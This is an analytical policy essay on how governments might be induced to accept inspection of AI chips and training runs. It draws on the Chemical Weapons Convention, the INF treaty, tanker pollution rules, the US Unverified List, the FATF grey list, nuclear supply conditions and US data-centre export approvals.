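If a government thinks a promised reward has only an even chance of arriving (q = 0.5), each unit cut from the cost of inspection, C, saves two units of promised reward. Avoiding a cost, unlike compensating for it, also doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise later. This matters more for AI than in Coe and Vaynman's model, where a state can end its exposure by shutting the inspectors out. If inspectors have already stolen an AI model, expelling them doesn't make it secret again.

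G depends on how good the inspection is. A state that expects to fool the inspectors gives up no forbidden activity, so its G is close to zero and it may accept readily. Such acceptance is easy to get but gives the other side very little information. Any way of cutting C therefore has to leave inspectors about as likely to catch a cheat as before.

Cutting C also makes refusals easier to interpret. A state that plans nothing forbidden has a G of zero, so only C can make it refuse. When C is high, innocent and guilty states may both refuse, which the United States failed to see in Iraq. If inspectors' requests kept C close to zero for an honest host, a refusal would be much stronger evidence that G is above zero.

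### Showing inspectors less

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for protecting a host's secrets during inspections. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it suspects, and the host can't simply refuse. But under rules called managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases it may admit only some members of the team to part of a site. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. Laboratories can also test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the results don't reveal the recipe for a legal product.

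Much of this would transfer easily to a chip count. The host could cover labels on network equipment, switch off the screens and let inspectors choose racks by lot. Covers help much less once inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, because the data they need to check also contains what the host wants to protect. The convention also provides little evidence of how managed access works under pressure, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

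A device that gives only a yes-or-no result can deal with part of the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, as part of a treaty to abolish medium-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. A later plan gave inspectors access to only one production plant, where a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type without revealing technical details of the others. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the plan transparent enough.

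The sensor was only part of the reason the two sides signed in 1987. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. This lowered the Soviet estimate of C.

For AI, the equivalent would be a machine that examines a training run and reports only whether it stayed within the limit. One report a day for a year adds up to 365 bits. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through the reports. But Daley warns that a series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite pictures, power-use data and job advertisements, or keeps them until better software can analyse them.

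Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to be "filterable". Designers would separate the evidence of compliance from other information, test how much leaks when someone asks the same question many times, and let the host check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks. It is unknown whether the approach would work against a state's intelligence service.

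### Guarantees built into the chip

A device that gives only yes-or-no answers still needs full access to what it checks, so the host has to trust it. Aarne and Petrie describe putting such a device, a small "guarantee processor", in a sealed package with the AI chip. It would produce claims that outsiders could check about what the chip has done or will do, while the host's weights and data stayed where they are. This would not remove the Chinese worry about hidden functions, since someone has to design and manufacture the extra processor.

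Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to make rivals trust the device. Experts from all sides could review an existing design, or the rivals could develop a new one together and justify each choice to each other. Two blocs that refuse to cooperate could each make a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

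Each bloc might also make the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to hold. Aarne and Petrie would not split up the guarantee processors this way, because a flaw in a processor that controls the chip's licence to operate could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. To guard against such abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

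A trusted design is no use if someone alters the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, random allocation of chips to customers and close examination of one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For 5,000 altered devices, perhaps enough for a secret training run, the probability is over 99 per cent. For a single altered device, which may be enough to steal a model, it is one in a thousand. Sampling therefore protects the agreement much better than it protects the host's secrets, which depend on the casing and the review of the design.

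Built-in guarantees would cover only new chips, so states would have to register the old ones or track them some other way. For existing chips, Baker and colleagues see more promise in outside devices that both sides have vetted, partly because engineers can design such devices for security from the start.

### Sites that both sides guard

Some checks, such as repeating part of a training run, require the host's files. Baker and colleagues propose doing these checks on small computing clusters, a reduced version of the neutral data centre that Harack, Trager and colleagues have in mind. Two rivals could guard a small cluster together much more easily than a data centre with 20,000 chips. But the host would still have to move valuable files into a room guarded partly by its rival.

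A neutral organisation could run the site instead. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state complied. Each side would have to believe that the organisation would report its rival's cheating and that its rival's spies had not joined the staff. In Iraq, the CIA gained access to the inspections even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

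Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. This preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system with legal powers and precedents that states could extend quickly if they later wanted more inspection.

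### Checking the ship instead of the captain

States can also lower C by choosing a rule that inspectors can check without seeing much. The rules on oil tankers, which both theories of compliance draw on, are the best-known example.

*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains why tankers polluted. After a delivery, a tanker used to fill some of its empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance and wash out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo was left in the tanks, or 400 tons on an average voyage, and the captain pumped it into the sea with the water. International rules later limited the discharge on each voyage to 1/15,000 of the tanker's cargo capacity. For a ship carrying 100,000 tons, this is less than 7 tons, a cut of about 98 per cent.

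The equipment rule cost owners much more than the discharge rule. Besides the separate ballast tanks, large tankers built after 1982 needed equipment for washing their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Separate tanks cost $5 million a ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the waste oil under the discharge rule could save $17,000 a voyage. The oil companies preferred the discharge rule, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rule.

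Owners nevertheless obeyed the equipment rule far better, although cost alone would predict the opposite. Part of the explanation is that the saving went to whoever owned the oil, and independent tankers often carried oil that belonged to someone else. A larger part is that breaches of the equipment rule were easier to detect, because inspectors could see in port whether a tanker had the equipment. Catching an illegal discharge usually took an aircraft or a patrol ship in the right place at the right time, and for some breaches only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute.

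Mitchell reports that shipping states accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. This is the sS term in the acceptance condition, a believable threat of something worse. Mitchell also stresses, in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994), that the rules succeeded because they took advantage of existing differences in what states and companies wanted. Countries that cared about clean beaches could check ships in their own ports without waiting for the countries that didn't.

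For AI compute, the tanker rules are a reason to check how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what locks they carry, rather than what each computation was for. Scher and Thiergart propose wiring chips in small groups, which keeps C low in this way but has a drawback under G. A rule against large, fast clusters forbids legitimate training as well as dangerous training, so honest companies lose more, as tanker owners did with their $5 million tanks.

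The comparison with ships is weaker in one respect, because AI equipment is easier to alter after an inspection. A shipowner can't remove a ballast tank between ports, but technicians could rewire a server hall after the inspectors leave, and software can change a chip's behaviour without anyone touching it. Rules on AI equipment would have to require seals or cameras between visits.

Port inspectors also checked ships at a place the shipowner did not control, and chip inspectors could do the same. A chip leaving a factory or crossing a border holds no model weights or customer data, so inspecting it there places almost no burden on its eventual owner. The countries that make the chips could carry out these checks without waiting for the countries that buy them, but inspectors would learn only how the chip was built and where it was going.

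## Removal from a restricted list as a reward for inspection

A government can restrict trade with a foreign firm by putting it on a list, then offer to remove the firm once government officials have inspected it. The government gives up very little by making this offer, since it only restores trade that it had restricted. In the acceptance condition, being on the list is the penalty S and removal is the reward R. The United States has run a scheme of this kind since October 2022 for firms that buy American technology, and the same export rules cover AI chips.

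### Sixty days, then sixty more

The Bureau of Industry and Security sends export control officers to carry out end-use checks on foreign buyers. An officer may visit before the goods ship, to check that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to check that the goods are there and being used as the buyer stated. In China each visit needs the government's consent, and the Ministry of Commerce often left requests pending for long periods, even when the firm was willing.

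On 7 October 2022 the Bureau set a penalty for that delay. Under a memorandum from Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, the host government has 60 days from the request to let the check go ahead. If it doesn't, the Bureau starts putting the firm on the Unverified List. A successful check takes the firm off that list, but if another 60 days pass without one, the Bureau asks a committee of several departments to move the firm to the much harsher Entity List. For firms already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days started the day the memorandum was issued. Axelrod kept the right to extend a deadline in rare cases, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List*. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that a company could go from unlisted to the Entity List in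 little more than four months because its government failed to act.

Being on the Unverified List mostly makes it less convenient for a firm to buy American goods. Exporters in the United States can no longer sell to it under licence exceptions, which let some controlled goods go abroad without an individual licence. For goods that need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the buyer, and it must report every physical shipment electronically. These rules don't forbid sales, but they give suppliers reasons to prefer other customers. Investors can react more strongly than the restrictions themselves would suggest. When the Bureau put two units of the Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics on the list in February 2022, the company's Hong Kong shares lost more than a fifth of their value before trading stopped.

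The Entity List restricts a firm's access to the goods themselves. Exporters need a licence for everything the firm's entry covers, which is often every item under American export rules, and officials often start by presuming they will refuse. How much this hurts the firm depends on who is issuing the licences. The Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The Bureau granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

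The Entity List is also harder to leave. A single official can take a firm off the Unverified List once it has shown that it is legitimate. Under the procedure described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the committee that runs the Entity List adds firms by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so the State, Defense or Energy Department can each block a removal that Commerce wants. The government can therefore reliably promise that a successful visit will end the restriction only while a firm is on the Unverified List.

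### The Chinese removals

Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official at the Bureau, testified that China had allowed no end-use checks for over two years before the October 2022 policy. *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) reports that the Bureau completed more than 130 in the year after it. The published rules record which Chinese firms came off the Unverified List because the Bureau had verified them, and which firms were added.

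| Rule | Chinese firms removed | Chinese firms added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 9 | 31 |
| December 2022 | 26 | 0 |
| August 2023 | 27 | 0 |
| December 2023 | 4 | 13 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), gives a net figure of 25 Chinese firms removed from the Unverified List in December 2022, but the Bureau's legal text, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), lists 26. The difference is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which builds chipmaking machines. It passed its check but was added to the Entity List the same day, for reasons unrelated to inspection.

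A comparison of the names in these rules shows that 11 of the 31 firms that joined the list in October 2022 came off 70 days later, in December. Another 11 came off in August 2023 and one in December 2023. The memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory moved to the Entity List, again for reasons the Bureau called unrelated to any check. The remaining seven do not appear among the removals in these rules.

The Bureau did not hold China strictly to its deadline. The second deadline for all 31 firms passed on 6 December 2022, but eleven of them stayed on the milder list until the following August, more than eight months later. Either the Bureau granted extensions or it decided that the Chinese government was no longer obstructing it. Such leniency is reasonable once a government has begun to cooperate, but it also teaches that government that scheduling some checks gets it more time on the others.

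### How much the threat explains

The best independent figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which counted the checks that the Bureau selected on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong: 84 in each of the fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The number nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022 and so almost exactly matches the first year of the policy.

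But other things changed besides the policy. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, which made every kind of visit easier. In the same months Beijing also admitted American audit inspectors, under a separate threat to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges, so it may have been more willing to concede on inspection generally. And nine Chinese firms came off the Unverified List the day the Bureau announced the policy. Seven of them had been on the list only since that February, according to Akin Gump. The checks on all nine must have succeeded before the two-step threat existed. That is hard to reconcile with Kurland's account, and it suggests that the older, milder threat had already begun to work.

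Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau, was also cautious. In December 2022 he said the Chinese ministry had become more forthcoming, but that he had seen such a change before and success depended on how long it lasted, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The threat probably did bring forward the first wave of checks, since those 26 firms came off the list within ten weeks, when China had only just begun to lift its Covid rules. It is harder to say how many of the later checks would have happened anyway.

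The same threat failed with Russia. In December 2022 the Bureau moved nine Russian firms from the Unverified List to the Entity List because Moscow would not schedule checks, and by January 2024 it had moved the rest. None of the rules in the table moved a Chinese firm for that reason. Washington had already cut Russia off from most controlled technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian firms lost little by being moved. Chinese firms were still buying American goods legally, so they had more to lose.

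The Chinese government also had little to hide at many of these sites. The organisations that came off the list in August 2023 included Hunan University, a food-control centre in Dandong and several makers of optical parts. C was small in the acceptance condition, because a foreign official who looks at a laboratory instrument in a university learns almost nothing of military value. These cases therefore provide little evidence on whether the same threat would get China to allow inspection of a data centre that trains its best models.

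### How thorough the visits were

The agreement that governs these checks allows the Bureau one full-time officer in China, according to a report by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Baker McKenzie summarised in *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. If that officer did most of the 130 checks, each took about two working days, including travel and paperwork. The chairman doubted that such checks could be meaningful and wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further.

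The Bureau had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to a bill in Congress reproduced on Congress.wiki. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and those officers did about 88 per cent of them, or nearly 150 each. At that pace an officer can confirm that a machine is in the right room, but could hardly test 50 randomly chosen chips in a hall of 20,000 and examine the seals.

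Even at their peak, the checks in China and Hong Kong reached only about one export shipment in 8,000, though that overstates the gap because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need checking. The auditors found more serious problems in how the Bureau handled checks it had already approved. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in the Bureau's database. Of those, 23 had never taken place, and they involved goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 were past their closing deadlines, half by more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the Bureau's internal watch list. Managers learned of all this from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot send reminders.

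This lowers s, the chance that a penalty follows. The 60-day deadlines lead to a penalty if a government keeps the officer out, but once the officer is inside, a penalty depends on someone in Washington reading the result and acting on it. A host that knows the follow-up is weak can satisfy the policy by letting the officer in, whatever the officer finds.

### The commerce secretary's visit

The day after the Bureau announced the August 2023 removals, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department includes the Bureau, would visit from 27 to 30 August, as The Star reported in *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023). Yang and Lin called the removals an olive branch in *China welcomes US removal of 27 Chinese entities from Unverified List*. During the visit, the two governments held the first meeting of a new group for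 exchanging information on export enforcement, and the Americans explained how they expected checks to work, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

Axelrod explained the removals more simply in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), saying that firms benefit when they or their governments cooperate. Both accounts can be true. The Bureau could not have arranged 27 visits in the week before the trip, and eleven of the firms had been waiting since October. The trip more plausibly affected when the Bureau published the removals than whether the checks took place. The legal text in the Federal Register (2023) gives no dates for individual checks, so outsiders can't tell how long the firms waited after passing. Despite the goodwill, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Unverified List* (2023) put 13 more Chinese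 parties on the list in the week of the December 2023 removals.

If diplomacy decides when a firm is removed from the list, the reward for accepting inspection becomes less certain. A company that admits inspectors when relations are bad may wait longer for removal than one that admits them just before a summit.

### The lists in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has been changing the Unverified List less often. Between late January and September 2025 it issued one rule changing the list, which added 18 parties, five of them in China and six in Finland, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025). The same rule removed five parties in China and the United Arab Emirates, according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* (2025).

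The Entity List grew more slowly in 2025 but briefly became harsher for the firms on it. Reuters counted 257 China-related additions in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Inside Retail's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026). In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list to companies that listed firms own, then suspended the extension that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 under the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). How severe a listing is therefore changes with trade talks, whatever the listed firms do.

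A firm can also leave a restricted list without a publicly known visit. In November 2025 the Bureau took a Chinese entity off the Entity List after a review and promises of better export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025).

Other governments can copy the method. The law firm Zhong Lun reports in *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* that China's Ministry of Commerce used its own watch list for the first time in that period, adding Japanese companies whose end users or end uses could not be confirmed.

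### A list for countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar to whole countries. The Group of Seven set up this intergovernmental body in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing too. It has about 40 members and publishes 40 recommendations on what a country's laws, banks and police should do. Assessors from other governments judge how well each country follows them.

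A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to fix them. If it fails, its government has to commit at a high political level to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF puts the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF reviews progress up to three times a year. When it judges the plan largely complete, it sends a team to confirm that the reforms are working and that the government still supports them. If the team is satisfied, the FATF removes the country from the list at its next full meeting. A country that refuses or stalls can end up on the blacklist, and the FATF asks all countries to take extra precautions or impose countermeasures against those on it.

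South Africa went through the whole sequence in 32 months. It joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 items to complete. The FATF judged them largely done in June 2025, its team visited in July, and South Africa came off the list in October. Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso were removed at the same meeting, which left 20 countries on the grey list. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the blacklist.

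Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat the FATF's grey list as reliable information about risk and move money away from listed countries, which gives people inside those countries a reason to press for reform. The FATF itself imposes no penalty on these countries and does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to them. Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF recommends sooner than unlisted countries did, and that the effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international financial markets. Listing therefore puts less pressure on a government that borrows little abroad.

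Listed countries differ from others in ways that also affect how soon they legislate, so the comparison alone can't establish cause, but separate research on capital flows supports the mechanism. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), by two economists at the International Monetary Fund, covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimates that listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its economic output. WuXi Biologics' share price also fell, by more than the legal effect of the Unverified List could justify.

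For AI compute, the lenders that finance data centres and the foreign companies that rent chips in them would play the role of the banks. A country that competes for data-centre investment could lose a lot if an independent body reported that it would not let inspectors count its chips. The two countries that matter most are much less exposed. The United States got the lowest possible mark in 2016 for knowing who really owns companies, but it has never been on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine pressed for that. A list's force depends on how much the listed country needs the markets that respond to it, and on whether members are willing to vote against that country.

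### Where the reward fails

Morse measured laws, which are easier to produce than a working police unit. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but most still did poorly when assessors checked whether the system caught anyone. The visit before removal is meant to test whether the system works, but it lasts days and the government knows when it is coming. A register of AI chips could pass the same test and still omit the data halls that matter. The exit visit for chips would have to include a random count of chips on the floor, at sites the host did not choose.

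Conditions for removal can also increase while a country is meeting them. Pakistan, which had left the grey list in 2015, returned to it in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. By June 2021 it had completed 26, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan of seven items, based on a separate assessment of its money-laundering controls. Pakistan came off in October 2022. The pressure did lead to more than changes on paper. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. But India's foreign minister reportedly told party colleagues in 2021 that his government had kept Pakistan on the list. A government that believes a rival can block its removal will estimate q, the chance that the reward arrives, at well below one, and will do less to earn the reward.

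The same problem affected a single firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which passed its inspection but ended up worse off because a different part of the American government had a different reason to restrict it. Under the Bureau's existing rules, removal does not prevent a later listing. Washington saw the two decisions as separate, and nobody would expect a successful inspection to protect a firm it suspects of arming China. But the case suggested to other Chinese companies that an inspection settles only one of the complaints against them. The more purposes a government uses a list for, the less credible its promise that inspection will get a firm removed.

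Washington restricts a rival country's leading AI companies because of what they are able to do, so a clean inspection would not remove the reason for the restriction. Removal from the list is a better reward for a cloud company in a third country that is under suspicion only because nobody has counted its chips.

Once a firm is off the list, the government has no further reward to offer and can only threaten to put it back. This suits a purchase of laboratory equipment, which an officer may need to see only once, but a data centre needs repeated inspection because its operators can alter it between visits. A reward that lasts only as long as inspectors have access, such as approved status for a data centre, avoids this problem better. Without such a reward, the threat of relisting has to be quick and believable, but the Bureau's record of unfinished follow-up makes it slow and hard to believe.

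These deadlines are long by the standards of AI. A blocked check does not start a firm's move to the Entity List for 120 days, and in that time a site with 20,000 H100-class chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the European threshold. It could also send the chips elsewhere and refill the racks. For AI compute, the first deadline would have to be measured in days, and some restriction, such as a halt on new chip deliveries, would have to apply from the request until the visit.

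The Bureau has started to apply the threat to countries as well as firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule on companies that rent out AI chips remotely, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that report on their chips. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export rules, and firms involved may go on the Entity List. All five countries want data centres, the kind of dependence that gave the grey list its force in Morse's study. Each government on the grey list also receives an itemised set of steps for getting off it.

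## Supplying goods on condition of inspection

Taking a firm off a list only restores trade that a government had stopped, whereas a supplier can offer goods that the buyer could not otherwise get, on condition that inspectors may track them. These goods are the reward R in the acceptance condition, and the supplier can hold some of them back because buyers return for fuel, spare parts and newer models. Sellers of nuclear equipment have sold on these terms since the 1950s.

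### Reactors and fuel

In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States sent heavy water to run it, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. The main exporting countries reacted by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and sets common conditions of sale.

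The chief condition is that the buyer admits inspectors from the IAEA. Under checks known as safeguards, they compare an operator's records of its nuclear material with what they count, weigh, seal and film. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A few states stayed outside the treaty, and for years a supplier could sell to them if the agency inspected only the goods in that sale. The buyer could then run an uninspected reactor a few miles from an inspected one. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material.

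Chip exporters face the same choice. If a seller's inspectors check only the chips it sold, they will miss a training run on another country's chips in the next hall.

Because inspectors had missed a secret programme in Iraq, the IAEA drew up a stricter agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, its research and its factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs that pick up traces of undeclared material. About 140 states had a protocol in force by the end of 2024.

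The protocol remains voluntary, because the Suppliers Group has never made it a general condition of sale. The Group asks for it only when a member sells technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Even then, it accepts a regional inspection system instead. This suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other and have no protocol.

The states that refuse the protocol give different reasons. Brazil worries about industrial secrets, and in 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels when inspectors came. It also says the nuclear powers should disarm before asking for more. Egypt will not take on new duties while Israel stays outside the treaty. Its refusal has done it little harm, since Russia's state company Rosatom is building four reactors there anyway. Saudi Arabia, which has wanted American reactors for years, still had no protocol in 2025. By contrast,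 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring the protocol into force and give up enrichment in return for a 2009 agreement with Washington. It now runs four South Korean reactors.

Iran has applied the protocol and then dropped it as part of its dispute over sanctions.

### Fewer visits for more access

States that accept the protocol can earn lighter routine inspection. Once the IAEA has examined a state's wider declarations and concluded that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can check some things less often. For spent reactor fuel, the usual interval between checks goes from three months to a year. In return, the state accepts short-notice visits at unpredictable times. By 2024, the IAEA had reached the peaceful-use conclusion for about 75 states.

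This reward lowers C, the cost of access, instead of raising R. It suits an honest state, which loses little from a surprise visit and saves the staff time that routine visits take up. A cheating state gains much less because it fears surprise visits most. But the reward comes slowly. Australia's protocol came into force at the end of 1997, and its lighter inspections began in 2001. Japan waited from the end of 1999 to September 2004. A data centre could replace all its chips in that time, so any similar reward for AI compute would have to arrive within months.

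### How India got its exemption

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, even after the 1992 rule. India went without most nuclear imports for three decades and built its own reactors. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the Suppliers Group to exempt it from the rule. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, kept the other eight outside them and accepted a much weaker version of the protocol.

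India held out and got the goods in return for only partial inspection, which could be read as a failure of the supply condition. But the embargo lasted 34 years, and India did open reactors that nobody could have visited otherwise. The case shows that suppliers find it hard to keep a condition in place against a buyer that matters to them for other reasons. Pakistan has no exemption, but China has gone on building reactors for it and says that an earlier contract covers them.

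The goods supplied may also help a state do what inspection is meant to prevent. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially when they felt threatened. States that already wanted weapons may have sought the cooperation, so the link may not be causal. The risk is more direct with chips, because the chips a supplier sends in return for inspection could be used in a forbidden training run.

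### Quotas for Cambodian factories

In the 1990s the United States limited how many garments each country could sell there. In a January 1999 agreement, it offered Cambodia larger quotas if conditions in its factories improved. The quotas already grew by 6 per cent a year. The agreement added a bonus of up to 14 per cent a year, and a later extension raised the maximum bonus to 18 per cent.

The first review, at the end of 1999, went badly, and the United States refused the full bonus. It offered 5 per cent if Cambodia let in monitors from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Cambodia agreed, and the bonus rose to 9 per cent and then, in 2004, to 14 per cent. The first three years of monitoring cost $1.4 million, of which the United States paid $1 million and the Cambodian government and the factory owners' association split the rest.

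At first, factories could choose whether to admit the monitors. But the extra quota went to the whole country, so factories gained just as much if they refused. The government solved this by giving quota only to factories that took part. A chip supplier that rewards a whole country would have the same problem, and would need the host government to pass the reward on only to data centres that accept inspection.

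In *Combining Global and Local Forces*, Polaski (2006) credits the scheme with better pay practices and with a fast-growing industry that buyers trusted. The size of the effect is uncertain because Polaski had worked on the agreement as an American official and there was no comparable group of factories without the bonus. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) used the monitors' records and found better compliance in factories that supplied brands with a reputation to protect. Improvement slowed after the programme stopped naming offending factories in 2006.

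A world trade agreement abolished the quotas on 1 January 2005, which ended the reward, but the monitors stayed. Cambodia still required garment exporters to take part, and foreign brands wanted the reports. Exports kept growing until the financial crisis of 2008, although American and European limits on Chinese clothing also helped for part of that time.

Acceptance of inspection can outlast the reward that first secured it if somebody else has come to want the inspectors' findings. For AI compute, that might be a bank that lends against a data centre, or a hospital that needs to know where its records are stored. Neither has much use for knowing how large a training run was, so their demand would support a chip count better than it would support checks on training.

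### Approved data centres

The closest thing to a nuclear supply condition for AI chips is a US scheme created on 2 October 2024 by the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Under the scheme, the US government would approve a foreign data centre once, and exporters could then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each sale. Licences can take months and officials can refuse them, so approval was very valuable to anyone building a large site on a schedule.

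An applicant had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who would check for missing chips and misuse of the computing power. It had to list its current and likely customers and describe its security, its network and its ties to firms on American restricted lists. After approval, it had to report every six months on which chips it had received, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could not pass the chips to anyone else in the country. A company could not qualify unless its government also gave Washington assurances about safe and secure use.

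Few AI proposals ask the host for as much information at once as this scheme, which asks for a customer list, half-yearly usage reports and a description of the network. Together these would tell a competitor a great deal. The scheme does not ask for the model's weights or training code, the two demands that companies fear most. The Federal Register text closed the scheme to China and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

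The reward in this scheme, unlike removal from a list, lasts only as long as the host meets the conditions. This gives the host a reason to keep admitting inspectors, but the US government could also change its mind and withdraw the reward. The scheme extended an older one for factories, including some in China. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw status under the older scheme from the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers. It did not accuse either firm of failing a review. Both firms later got yearly permission instead. A data centre owner who saw this would lower its estimate of q, the chance that the reward arrives and stays.

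### The licences for G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi that once had close links with Chinese technology firms. American officials did not want advanced chips going to a company with those links. G42 promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, in a deal backed by assurances between the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

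Commerce described the conditions only as rigorous security and reporting requirements, so outsiders don't know what its inspectors are allowed to do. The case does show how much a buyer will change to get chips. G42 gave up a supplier, rebuilt part of its business and accepted outside scrutiny, with its government's support. The incentives were strong, because no other country sold comparable chips in quantity and the Emirates had made AI central to their economic plans.

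The licences also show the value of delivering in stages. If 35,000 chips arrive in five equal lots, the supplier can still withhold four fifths of them after the first inspection. After the last delivery, it can withhold only repairs, software updates and any newer chips. This gives it less leverage than nuclear suppliers have, because a reactor without new fuel stops within a year or two, while a chip may run for five years or more without help from its maker.

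### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Congress has been considering, would require advanced chips sold abroad to carry a "security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one such mechanism, along with about three other kinds, such as checking a chip's location over the network. The Commerce Secretary would choose among them, so the law could take full effect without any inspections.

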